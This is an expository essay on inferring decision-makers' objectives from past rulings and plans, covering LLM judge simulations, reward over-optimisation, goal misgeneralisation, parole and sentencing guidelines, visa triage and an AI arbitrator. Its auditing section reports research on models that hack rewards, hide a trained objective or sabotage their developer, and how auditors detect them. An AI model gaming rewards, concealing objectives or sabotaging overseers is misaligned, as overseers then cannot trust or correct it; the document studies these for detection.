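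The profiles also come entirely from opinions, so they record a justice's stated philosophy. A profile might predict votes because it reveals whether the justice is liberal or conservative, much as a position on Martin and Quinn's line does. It would not reveal an influence the justice never wrote about, such as the sympathy that went unmentioned in the war-crimes appeal.

In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked models to produce a named justice's next question in an oral argument, to help lawyers practise. Some prompts described the justice's judicial philosophy and political leaning, and some systems could look up past voting patterns. Human annotators often found the questions realistic, and the questions covered most of the legal issues raised in the real arguments.

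However, the models asked too narrow a range of questions and were too agreeable. To test for agreeableness, Zhang and colleagues wrote scenes in which the advocate was rude to the court, raised political points that the justice would reject, or suddenly argued for the other side. A real justice would be expected to object, but the simulated ones often didn't. A convincing question in a justice's style is therefore weak evidence that the model would pursue the justice's aims in an unusual conversation.

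Other researchers have given models a motive directly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, simulated Chinese civil trials with judges instructed to be formalist, empathetic, impatient or sensitive to public opinion. They report that changing such conditions systematically altered the simulation. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), models given different juror profiles made decisions that reflected ideology or affinity with the defendant, as human jurors sometimes do. These results suggest that the right instructions can make a model act on considerations outside the law, even though Posner and Saran's prompts did not work on GPT-4o. But the researchers chose the motives themselves, so these experiments don't test whether a model could discover that a particular judge is, for example, impatient.

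### Training on a judge's record

*Fine-tuning*, which continues a model's training on new examples, gives the model more information about a judge than a prompt can. In *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance*, Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 4, using a dataset of 13,937 UK Employment Tribunal decisions, to predict whether the claimant won, lost, partly won or had some other outcome. In one version, the text given to the model included the judge's identity. In another, the system learned a list of numbers for each judge, and a separate component controlled how much those numbers affected each prediction.

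The version with learned numbers had an F1 score of 65.2, averaged equally over the four outcomes, about five points higher than the best version that generated its answer as text. Sójka and colleagues also changed the judge while keeping the case the same, to see when the prediction changed. This experiment on the system shows which differences between judges' records it has stored. Unless cases are assigned to judges at random, some of those differences may come from their caseloads.

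This system was trained to imitate decisions, like the single-judge models that Zambrano fitted to French custody rulings. Neither study tested whether the models also imitate the judges' motives. To find out, a researcher could fine-tune a model on the past rulings of a group of judges, then give the model and the judges new cases that vary sympathy and precedent, as in the war-crimes experiment. If sympathy affected the judges and the fine-tuned model but not the original model, the fine-tuning would have passed on the influence of sympathy.

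The training files would have to contain the details that affected the judges. If the model learned only from written judgments that left those details out, it might be unable to connect them with the rulings. The experiment would also need judges with long records who were willing to take part. Zambrano considered testing judges on identical files but found recruitment impractical, because judges tend to take offence at the suggestion that their rulings are inconsistent.

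## Training a system to pursue a recovered objective

A model fine-tuned on a judge's record predicts what the judge would decide. An engineer could instead fit a reward function to the record and train another system to choose whatever scores highest on it. Errors in the fit matter more when a system is trained on the function. An error makes a description of past rulings slightly wrong, but a system that maximises the function searches for the highest-scoring options, which include some that the function scores too highly.

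A close fit can lead to a bad choice. Suppose a judge who releases defendants also decides how many times a month they must check in with a supervision officer. Check-ins remind people of their court dates, but too many make them lose their jobs. The judge's real objective gives x check-ins a month a value of 8x − x², which is highest at four. The judge has only ever ordered between zero and three, so an analyst calculates the values of those options and fits the line 1 + 5x to them.

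| Check-ins a month | Value to the judge | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 15 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 21 |
| 10 | −20 | 51 |

The score is never wrong by more than one point across the past decisions. But a system that can order up to ten check-ins will order ten, which the judge would consider much worse than no supervision.

The overrated option can also be something that already happens, but rarely. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a text generator that produces a good answer 49 percent of the time, a mediocre one 49 percent of the time and a bad one 2 percent of the time. The answers' true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, but a faulty reward function scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The function looks sound in ordinary use because it ranks the two common answers correctly.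 A system that maximises it gives the bad answer every time, and average acceptability falls from about 0.74 to 0.4.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. It is hard to measure because nobody can read people's true preferences and compare them with the score. To avoid this problem, Leo Gao and colleagues in 2023 replaced human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model, trained other reward models on its judgements, and optimised a language model against those. As the language model's behaviour moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose at first, then stalled or fell.

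Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far an engineer can safely optimise with a given amount of data. In a simplified model, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true rewards among possible responses, K measures how far the system has moved from its original behaviour, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. Once K is larger than the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit and may start to exploit errors in the fit. More data helps only slowly, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the second term's limit by about 40 percent.

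The experiments by Aouad and colleagues fit this pattern well. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of log M, even when random noise reversed about a third of the comparisons. This is mildly encouraging for courts, since judges are inconsistent too. More data averages out random noise, but it would not correct a judge's consistent overestimate of risk. The gold scores also came from a model, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

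The formula also suggests that over-optimisation is a smaller danger for some systems used in courts than for others. Picking the better-scoring of two random responses gives a K of about 0.19, while picking the best of 8,192 gives about 8. A system that can only release or detain therefore has little room to find an overrated option, much less than one that sets conditions or drafts written reasons.

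In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) produced an extreme case with legal questions. They rewarded Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, for citations, legal jargon and length, but never for correct answers. On 320 yes-or-no questions, its accuracy fell from 50 percent, which is chance, to 7.2 percent.

Most of the fall came from missing answers. The model had to put its answer at the end, but the reward kept rising with length past the point where the system cut responses off. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90 to 10.9 percent. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet say whether the model learned to avoid answering or just ran out of space. When it did answer, it was right 65.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.6 percent before, but the new figure is based on only about 35 answers. In one test set, every case name Sahoo and Shenk extracted from its responses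 passed a check, but the check tested only whether the name looked like a real citation, so it would not catch invented cases.

Few engineers would choose a reward as crude as the one Sahoo and Shenk wrote by hand, but a learned reward can pick up similar flaws that nobody chose. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A reward model fitted to judicial opinions might similarly favour opinions that merely sound judicial.

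### Goals that fit the training cases equally well

A system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the reward was correct, because the agent had received it only when it collected the coin. But going to the end of the level had earned the same reward throughout training.

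*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines training as ambiguous between two objectives if the same decision rules are optimal for both in every training situation. Many training methods may then produce a system that pursues the unintended objective outside those situations. The result establishes that this can happen but does not estimate how often it does.

The same thing could happen in a court that issues a warrant whenever someone misses a hearing. An engineer might train a bail system to minimise missed hearings and get one that minimises warrants instead. Nobody would notice until the court stopped issuing warrants for a first missed hearing and the system started releasing people who were likely to miss one.

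Recent experiments have found or induced similar failures in language models. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every training question was option A. The training data contained no errors, but the model learned to choose option A by its position instead of its content, and its behaviour also changed on data outside its training set.

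In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a generalization failure to study how it works. They first trained a small model to respond as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. The team then rewarded correct answers to A questions, without rewarding either name. The model took on the Alice character almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on A questions and fell from 40 percent to zero on B questions.

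The model still had the ability to answer the B questions, since they were the same questions. Training had selected between two ways of behaving that the model already had, and nothing in the training cases favored a behavior that also worked elsewhere. In another version, the labels were years, and training on tasks from 2025 improved performance on those tasks but not on tasks from 2026 or 2027. Real systems are unlikely to fail in such a clear-cut way, but court files do carry dates, statute numbers and forms that change after a reform.

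### What production planners were trying to do

An industrial case study gives more reason for hope about recovered objectives. In *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied a Dow chemical plant that makes eight products in a fixed order on one production unit. Planners decide how long to make each product before switching to the next. After interviewing a planner, the team listed seven things that planners might want to avoid: the cost of holding stock, stock above or below a target range at the start or end of a production run (four separate terms), irregular production cycles, and gaps in production. They then used inverse optimisation to find the weights on these terms that brought 50 past plans as close as possible to optimal.

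The team compared the resulting plans with the planners' own in 20 cases not used for fitting, and repeated this with five random splits of the data. A model that minimised only holding costs kept far less stock than the planners did. The seven-term model came closer, but it was less accurate for later parts of the plan. It gave holding costs zero weight and put large weights on shortages and irregular cycles.

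Dixit and colleagues turned the fitted weights into eleven statements about the planners' priorities and asked an expert planner about each. The expert confirmed nine. Some of these, such as that planners want to avoid idle time, were weak tests because a planner had suggested the seven terms. The weights also correctly showed that shortages matter more to planners than excess stock, which is more informative.

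The expert rejected the other two statements. The first was that planners care more about stock at the end of a run than at the start. The expert said any preference would be the reverse, because planners have more opportunity to change the end of a run later. When the team let the weights vary over the plan, the order reversed. The second statement was that planners balance idle time against keeping stock within its targets. The expert said planners almost never idle the plant on purpose. The past plans contained a few short gaps, perhaps for reasons outside the model, and these may have kept the weight on idle time too low.

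An error like this may do little harm to predictions, but a machine that adopted the objective could stop the plant to keep stock within its targets, which the planners would not normally do. The zero weight on holding costs creates a similar problem. According to the expert, planners don't calculate these costs but control stock by keeping it within the target ranges, so a machine with the learned weights would depend on someone else to set sensible ranges. The study compared the model's plans with the planners' but did not use the model's plans to run the plant, so it can't show how often such problems would arise.

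The team also had information about the plant that a court record lacks about a judge's decisions. Equipment and business rules determine which plans are possible. The demand forecast is on file, so the analyst knows much of what the planners believed when they made each plan. A single plan covers 200 time periods and contains many decisions, and planners have less reason than judges to hide their priorities. However, the team had to assume that several planners shared one objective, as analysts do when they pool decisions from several judges.

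Even with these advantages, Dixit and colleagues could not fully separate the planners' beliefs from their aims. When they let the weights vary by product, the weight on shortages was much larger for some products than for others. Planners may have considered those products more important. But the team points out that forecasts for those products may have been consistently too low, which would give planners another reason to keep extra stock.

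### How to tell which objective a system has

Anyone can read the seven weights in the planning model, but a neural network trained to maximise a reward contains no such list. To identify its objective, an auditor has to either test the network on cases where the possible objectives would lead to different decisions or examine its internal activity.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes a simple test of the first kind. A simulated mouse collects keys to open chests, and in the test levels it can reach at most three chests. If it carries more than three keys, it is probably giving too much weight to collecting keys. An auditor could test the bail system in the same way, with files in which a missed hearing leads to no warrant. But the auditor would first have to suspect that the system gave weight to warrants.

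*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a 2025 experiment in which Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a model's objective without knowing what to look for. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models and not to reveal that it did so. This hidden objective was close to the over-optimisation described above. Other teams then investigated the model by talking to it and examining its internal activity and training data.

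*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. An outside auditor who can only question a court's system would be in a similar position to that team.

Later work has partly automated such audits. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the methods that the AI company Anthropic uses on its own models. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs hadn't been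 trained to hide what they did, so this test was easier than the 2025 one.

AuditBench allows a much broader comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. They varied how they implanted the behaviour and how they trained the model not to disclose it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The team counted a success if any guess was right.

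The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 percent with the best tool. That tool used another AI model to write many varied openings of texts, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. The tool helped partly because the investigator used simpler tools poorly on its own.

Tools for inspecting the models' internal activity helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they made the investigator slightly worse on average. One of these tools, a *sparse autoencoder*, breaks a network's activity into features that people can try to interpret. On one model that opposed AI regulation, it raised the number of successes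 from one in 16 to eight, because features related to AI governance led the investigator to ask about that subject. The investigator succeeded 15 times on that model with a tool that made it continue responses it had not begun itself.

These results favour behavioural tests, but they depend on the investigator as well as the tools. With another model, the sparse autoencoder found features closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the investigator still failed to guess it. A more capable investigator might do better. The two methods can also work together. In the AI regulation case, the investigator used internal evidence to decide what to ask, and the model's answers confirmed what that evidence had suggested.

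Auditing a learned system used in court could be easier or harder. It could be easier because the system's developers would have no obvious reason to train it to hide its objective. It could be harder because a preference for avoiding warrants would emerge during ordinary training, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such behaviours may be harder to find than deliberately implanted ones. Many of their implanted behaviours are also habits, such as becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on, and an auditor who finds a habit still has to work out what objective, if any, it serves.

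### Limits, uncertainty and questions

The simplest protection against over-optimisation is to limit how far the system can move from past decisions. In the supervision example, a system restricted to between zero and three check-ins would choose three, which is worth 15 to the judge, while the best possible choice is worth 16. *PIRA* (2025) notes that such limits often leave some of a system's potential unused. The limits also keep the system close to past mistakes, and they do little about goal misgeneralisation, because the unintended goal may require no unusual behaviour until circumstances change.

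Another approach is to keep several possible objectives instead of choosing one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that engineers often do this with an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained reward models whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. Suppose the analyst in the supervision example keeps both the straight line and the curve 8x − x², and the system rates each option by the lower of its two scores. It then chooses four check-ins, which is best for the judge. But if the analyst keeps two slightly different straight lines, both give ten check-ins the highest score, and the system chooses ten. *PIRA* describes the protection from ensembles as partial. For a court, the analyst would need to include objectives that differ in substance, such as one that penalises missed appearances and one that penalises warrants.

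More varied training can separate such objectives in advance. If the coin had moved around during training, going to the end of the level would not have reliably earned the reward. Courts can't vary real cases this freely, but engineers could add invented case files in which a missed hearing leads to no warrant. As with behavioural tests, someone has to think of the alternative objective first.

Asking the decision-maker can reveal alternatives that nobody had considered, as the Dow planner's comments on idle time did. In the supervision example, a single question about whether ten check-ins are too many would expose the error. Continuing to ask helps because a system in training moves into situations that earlier answers didn't cover. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, although each round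 helps less than the one before.

The form of the question put to judges also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. A judge who reviews a system's recommendations along with its written reasons could be misled in the same way. Judges are less likely to be misled this way if they compare outcomes described by someone other than the system, such as a court's work in two different months.

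## Parole, sentencing, visa and arbitration systems built from past decisions

In the 1970s, researchers modelled how long the United States Board of Parole had been keeping people in federal prison, and the Board adopted the model as its policy. This went further than the Dow case, in which researchers recovered the planners' weights but nobody used them to run the plant.

Federal judges then set the outer limits of a prison term, and the Board decided when to release the prisoner within those limits. Critics accused it of treating similar people differently. Its chairman, Maurice Sigler, said in a January 1973 speech that the Board could list the factors it considered, including the offence, criminal record, schooling, military service and drinking, but did not know how much weight it gave to each. For example, he couldn't say whether a good military record outweighed a history of alcohol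 problems.

Written reasons would not have shown how much weight the Board gave each factor. The Board could give two similar bank robbers the same reasons, that they were likely to break the conditions of parole and that early release would make the crime seem less serious, and still make one wait three years and the other five.

### How the Board's record became a grid

The researchers, who worked for the National Council on Crime and Delinquency, asked Board members to rate real cases as they decided them over six months. Three ratings mattered most: the severity of the offence, the prisoner's prospects on parole and the prisoner's behaviour in prison. Severity and parole prospects predicted fairly accurately how long the Board would make a young prisoner wait for a review. Behaviour in prison was closely related to the Board's decision at the review.

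The team then told the Board that its members could rank the offences themselves and decide how long each kind of prisoner should serve. They were reluctant to do this until they knew the method better, so they asked for a table based on their decisions over the previous two years. They planned to test the table for six months and then change whatever they disliked.

To build the table, the team calculated the median time served for each type of offence and put offences with similar medians into the same severity level. It divided the prisoners at each level into four groups by their prospects on parole and found the median time served in each group. Two staff members smoothed irregular figures by eye. The team then added some months on either side of each median to make a range, and acknowledged that the width was arbitrary.

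An offence therefore counted as severe if the Board had kept people in prison for a long time for it. If the Board had been too harsh on forgers, the table would have listed forgery as a serious crime. The Board could correct such results by vote, and soon began to do so. After three months it classed breaches of the military draft law as moderately severe, and the first revision of the table moved them down a level.

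Hoffman (1975), in *Federal Parole Guidelines*, describes the system after three years of use. These were the ranges for adults, in months, including time in jail before the sentence:

| Severity of offence, with an example | Very good prospects (9–11 points) | Good (6–8) | Fair (4–5) | Poor (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: minor theft | 6–10 | 8–12 | 10–14 | 12–16 |
| Low moderate: theft from the mail, under $1,000 | 8–12 | 12–16 | 16–20 | 20–25 |
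| Moderate: forgery, $1,000 to $19,999 | 12–16 | 16–20 | 20–24 | 24–30 |
| High: organised vehicle theft | 16–20 | 20–26 | 26–32 | 32–38 |
| Very high: robbery | 26–36 | 36–45 | 45–55 | 55–65 |

A sixth level, for crimes such as kidnapping and wilful homicide, had no ranges because there were few cases and they differed too much.

The points come from a *salient factor score*, which the team fitted to what prisoners did after release rather than to the Board's decisions. The team followed 2,483 people released in 1970 for two years. An outcome was favourable if the person received no new sentence of 60 days or more and did not return to prison for breaking parole. The team chose nine facts, from more than sixty recorded about each person, that were related to the outcome in a group of 902, and tested the score on the other 1,581. In the test group, 91 percent of people with very good scores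 had a favourable outcome, compared with 55 percent of those with poor scores.

The grid therefore combines a forecast learned from outcomes with lengths of imprisonment learned from decisions. Selective labels affect this forecast less than they affect a bail forecast, because the sample included people whom the Board refused to parole and who left prison when their sentences ended.

### Scoring one prisoner

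Suppose a prisoner named Walter forged cheques worth $10,000. He has one earlier conviction, for which he paid a fine. He had a job until his arrest but never finished high school, and he plans to live alone after his release.

| Item | Points available | Walter's points |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier convictions (one point for one or two) | 2 | 1 |
| No earlier incarcerations (one point for one or two) | 2 | 2 |
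| Aged 18 or over when first committed to an institution | 1 | 1 |
| Present offence did not involve car theft | 1 | 1 |
| Never had parole revoked or committed a new offence on parole | 1 | 1 |
| No history of heroin or opiate dependence | 1 | 1 |
| Finished high school or an equivalent | 1 | 0 |
| Worked or studied full-time for at least six of the last 24 months in the community | 1 | 1 |
| Plans to live with a spouse or children | 1 | 0 |
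| Total | 11 | 8 |

Forgery of $10,000 counts as a moderate offence and a score of eight counts as good, so Walter's range is 16 to 20 months. If he has already spent four months in custody, the hearing panel would normally schedule a review 12 to 16 months later. He would then have a strong chance of release if he had behaved well. In the first half of 1975, about 81 percent of regular review hearings ended in parole.

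If Walter were going home to a wife, he would score nine and his range would fall to 12 to 16 months. He would be freed about four months sooner because living with a family predicted success on parole, whether or not the Board thought married forgers deserved shorter terms. Someone who considered this unfair could now object to a specific item in a published score.

In the grid, the effect of risk also depends on the severity of the crime. At the middle of each range, a forger with poor prospects serves 13 months longer than one with very good prospects (27 months instead of 14). For robbers, the difference is 29 months (60 instead of 31). The Board could have wanted to prevent new crimes and expected a robber's next crime to be worse than a forger's. It could also have thought that a long criminal record made a serious crime more blameworthy, since earlier convictions and incarcerations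 account for four of the eleven points. The researchers had made the Board's decision rule explicit, but the rule was compatible with either motive.

The Board's members may have had no common motive to find. *The Utilization of Experience in Parole Decision-Making*, a summary of the project by Gottfredson, Wilkins and colleagues, reports that decision-makers could use different information to reach the same conclusion about a case, and that they disagreed about which information was most important. They agreed much more closely about the severity of offences. A table of medians could describe the Board's decisions well even if it did not describe how any member reached them.

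The prisoners' files were a further weakness. Gottfredson and colleagues call the poor quality of the available information a fundamental problem in improving parole decisions. They suggest that, with such data, simple statistical methods might work better in practice than sophisticated ones.

### Departures with reasons

A panel could go outside the range if it explained why. It could also override the salient factor score, for example if a prisoner scored well but had a severe history of addiction. Hoffman prints a sample notice for a prisoner who had stolen several cars. The offence was of high severity and the score was four, which gave a range of 26 to 32 months. The prisoner had already served 25 months, but the panel went above the range because the thefts were part of a large, continuing conspiracy and the prisoner had recently committed two serious breaches of discipline.

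Panels also went below the range, citing reasons such as serious illness, exceptional progress in a prison programme, or time already spent in state custody on other charges. When the Board refused parole, it gave the prisoner the severity rating, an item-by-item score, the range and the reason for any departure. One federal court commented that a prisoner could hardly ask for a more objective and informative evaluation.

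The Board tried the guidelines in five north-eastern institutions from October 1972 and extended them to all federal parole decisions at the end of 1973. In the first four months, panels stayed within the range in 63 percent of initial decisions. Hoffman reports 83.8 percent for 5,993 initial hearings in the first half of 1975, with 8.7 percent below the range and 7.5 percent above it. Panels were probably following the guidelines more closely, but some of the increase may have occurred because the Board had revised its list of offences and because Hoffman counts a decision as within the guidelines if the judge's minimum or maximum sentence forced the panel to go outside the range.

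The Board planned to review the grid every six months. The range for a high-severity offence and fair prospects was 26 to 32 months, or three months on either side of 29. If the median for new decisions rose to 31 and the Board approved the change, the range would become 28 to 34.

These later decisions were weaker evidence of the Board's views than the original ones, because the panels had seen the grid before deciding. If the median stayed at 29, the panels might have agreed with the range or just followed it. Bex and Prakken's warning that a model of court decisions looks more accurate when people obey it applies here too. The written departures were more informative, since each recorded a case in which a panel thought the usual range was wrong. The researchers used recurring explanations to list situations, such as pending deportation, in which a panel might consider a departure.

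Leslie Wilkins, who directed the project with Don Gottfredson, thought the grid could make decisions *fair*, in the sense that similar prisoners would serve similar terms. A *just* decision would also have to meet a standard outside the record. A Board could be fair by Wilkins's definition even if it kept every forger in prison for twice as long as forgery deserved.

### Why the Sentencing Commission began with past sentences

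Parole guidelines encouraged reformers to propose similar ones for judges, and Congress adopted the idea in the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984. The Act also ended the system in which a judge announced a term and the parole authorities decided how much of it the offender would serve. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Appendix B Part II* explains that Congress objected to this system because it wanted honesty in sentencing.

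Congress assigned a new Sentencing Commission to write the guidelines. The Act lists four purposes of a sentence without ranking them: just punishment, deterrence, keeping dangerous people away from the public, and rehabilitation.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission (1987) says it was urged to choose between two views of punishment. Supporters of "just deserts" wanted punishment to match the offender's blame and the harm done. Supporters of crime control wanted whatever punishment would most reduce future crime. The Commission refused to choose, arguing that Congress had refused too, that few theorists held either view in a pure form, and that the two views generally led to the same result in practice.

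It started instead from existing sentences and gave each camp a reason to accept them. People who believe in just deserts may admit that nobody can say exactly how many months a particular fraud deserves, and those who believe in crime control may admit that the data do not show which sentence would prevent the most fraud. Both might then respect the distinctions that judges and legislators had made over many years.

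The argument supports the distinctions better than it supports the sentence lengths. Under almost any theory of punishment, a robbery in which someone is hurt is worse than one in which nobody is. How much longer the robber should serve depends on whether the extra time is meant to reflect the injury, discourage other robbers or keep this one away from the public.

The Commission's staff studied more than 10,000 detailed case files and less detailed records of nearly 100,000 convictions. They wanted to find the typical sentence for a first-time offender convicted at trial, because the guidelines would deal separately with criminal records and guilty pleas. Few of the roughly 40,000 people convicted in 1985 fit that description, so the staff used a statistical model to estimate how the courts would have treated such defendants, which made the new system's baseline partly an extrapolation.

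In the guidelines, the Commission turned the results into 43 offence levels. Adding six levels roughly doubles a sentence, so each level adds about 12 percent. The Commission left out any factor that would change a sentence by less than that. This excluded many details that a judge might notice, but an earlier attempt to include them had produced rules that the Commission found too complex to be workable.

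The Commission warned against inferring a judge's aims from its estimates. One judge might be lenient with a drug user because addiction reduces self-control, another might impose a long term to prevent an early return to crime, and a third might ignore drug use. The model combined all three approaches. It also mixed the judges' decisions with those of the parole and prison authorities, who helped determine how long people served.

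### Where the Commission changed past practice

The Commission did not copy every pattern it found. Courts had been giving considerably lower sentences for embezzlement, fraud and tax evasion than for equivalent thefts. The Commission saw support in the records of Congress for tougher treatment of white-collar crime, so it lowered the average sentence for theft slightly and raised the averages for the other crimes to match.

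Courts had also punished robbing an individual much less severely than robbing a bank, even after the staff adjusted for other differences. The Commission found no persuasive reason for this and largely removed the distinction. It substantially raised sentences for murder, rape and aggravated assault. A recent statute required much longer terms for drug offences than judges had been imposing, but the Commission kept an increase for weapons that it had found in past sentences.

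Past sentences offered little guidance for some crimes. The statistics explained firearms sentences poorly, so the staff read case files, consulted people who worked in the courts, and then wrote a rationale that roughly fitted existing practice. The Commission used the robbery factors for extortion. It also set longer robbery sentences for worse injuries, as with assault, even though the robbery data did not distinguish between degrees of injury.

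A system trained only to imitate judges would have kept the lighter sentences for fraud and the gap between robbing a person and robbing a bank. The Commission could remove them because its staff had expressed past practice as offences and sentence increases that people could compare. But removing them also required a view of what sentences should be, which could not come from the data.

### Robinson's dissent

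One commissioner, Paul Robinson, thought the Commission had never worked out such a view. In *Dissenting View of Commissioner Paul H. Robinson* (1987), he accused his colleagues of replacing the rational system that Congress wanted with "mathematical averages of past sentences".

His main argument concerns a young addict who sells drugs to acquaintances to pay for his own habit. One judge sends him to prison for a long time to deter other sellers. Another gives him a very short term followed by supervised treatment, hoping to cure his addiction. Suppose the terms are 60 months and four months. Each judge followed a sensible policy, but the average of 32 months follows neither, because it is too short to deter other sellers as the first judge intended and includes none of the second judge's treatment.

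The same objection applies to fitting one reward function to judges' pooled decisions. The function may fit the group's decisions reasonably well and still describe an aim that none of the judges holds.

Robinson also argued that the method broke the law. The Act required the Commission to find out the average sentences but added that it "shall independently develop a sentencing range" consistent with the purposes of sentencing. The Commission cited the same provision in its own defence. Since the Commission had to study the averages but could not be bound by them, the dispute is over whether its changes to them amounted to independent development.

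Robinson's objection to the data is easier to check. He said the estimates of time served covered only people who went to prison, while about half of federal offenders had received other sanctions, such as fines or probation. Suppose five of ten offenders receive probation and the other five serve 12 months each. The average is 12 months for those imprisoned but six months for all ten, so a guideline of 12 months for everyone would double the total time served. The Commission's research director told Robinson that the staff had sometimes reduced the averages to allow for probation, but Robinson could not establish when or how.

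He concluded that the guidelines had not even followed past practice, because they required imprisonment in all but the most minor cases. The Commission accepted that there would be fewer very lenient and very harsh sentences, and said this was the purpose of a narrow range. That explains why sentences would be closer together, but not why the centre of the range should ignore people who had received probation.

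Robinson thought there were often good reasons to imprison people for longer than in the past, but he wanted the Commission to choose longer terms for a stated purpose.

Some of his examples of irrational results are stronger than others. He complains that the guidelines permit the same sentence for aggravated assault as for smuggling $11,000 worth of fish, but the ranges, 18 to 24 months and 12 to 18 months, overlapped only at 18 months. A better example is the identical range of two to eight months for altering one vehicle identification number and for injuring someone while operating a bus, train or similar carrier under the influence of drugs. Starting from past sentences had not prevented such anomalies.

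Robinson proposed that the Commission reverse its order of work by first setting sentences to serve the statutory purposes, then comparing them with past practice and closely examining any large differences. He said that Minnesota and Washington had similarly rejected the purely descriptive approach. His proposal would have made the guidelines easier to defend and interpret, because a judge with an unusual case could have asked which sentence best served the stated policy. But the Commission would still have had to choose between deterring drug sellers and treating the addict. Robinson thought either policy could be rational, and the Act did not specify which should take priority.

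The guidelines took effect in November 1987 despite his objections. They bound federal judges until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory.

### Canada's visitor visas

Canada's immigration department uses past decisions more selectively than either American body did. It derived rules from officers' past approvals of visitor visas and uses them to identify simple applications. When an application satisfies the rules, the system approves the applicant's eligibility, which includes being likely to leave at the end of the visit. An officer still checks for reasons to keep the applicant out, such as a criminal record. The system cannot refuse anyone. If an application does not satisfy the rules, an officer assesses it in the ordinary way.

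This arrangement copies only the decisions on which officers rarely disagreed. Suppose the rules cover types of application that officers approved 98 percent of the time. Officers would have refused about 20 out of 1,000 such applications, but the system marks all 1,000 as eligible, so any mistake it makes about eligibility favours the applicant.

The ban on automated refusals does not remove the effects of earlier refusals. Suppose officers distrusted applicants from one region and approved only 80 percent of them, but approved 98 percent of applicants from elsewhere with equally good papers. A rule that automatically approved only groups with a past approval rate of at least 98 percent would exclude the first group, if it could tell the two apart. The system would refuse none of those applicants, but they would wait longer than everyone else for a decision from an officer who might share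 the old distrust.

A record of approvals also contains only the officers' decisions, not whether the visitors went home. The rules could reproduce the officers' confidence in a type of applicant even if that confidence was unjustified.

The safeguards come from the department's own description of the design, which does not show how officers behave. An officer who knows that the simple cases have already been removed may become more suspicious of the rest. An independent evaluator could test this by sending a random sample of simple applications through the ordinary process without telling the officers, and by comparing refusal rates for similar applications before and after the system was introduced. Comparing waiting times between nationalities would show who benefits from the faster route.

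### An arbitrator trained on construction awards

The American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers disputes for parties who have agreed to stay out of court, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025. The system handles construction disputes that the parties argue on documents alone. The Association says it trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and that a human arbitrator signs each new award.

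Construction disputes are a sensible place to begin because the contract specifies much of what a bail statute leaves open. It sets out what the builder must build, by when and for how much, so the system has less need to infer an objective from earlier arbitrators' decisions. The parties have also agreed to arbitrate, whereas a defendant has no choice about appearing in a bail court.

The system could still learn habits that the contract does not support from the past awards. Suppose a builder claims $100,000 for extra work, the owner admits owing $40,000, and arbitrators in such cases tend to award $70,000. The work may be worth about that much, or the arbitrators may be splitting the difference. If the system learns to split the difference, a builder who raises the claim to $160,000 will receive $100,000 for the same work. Human arbitrators might notice that builders had started to inflate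 their claims, but a system fitted to earlier awards would have no examples of this.

The total number of awards is weak evidence of whether the system has learned enough. If the 1,500 awards were spread evenly over 15 types of dispute, there would be 100 of each type, and fewer still involving any unusual contract term.

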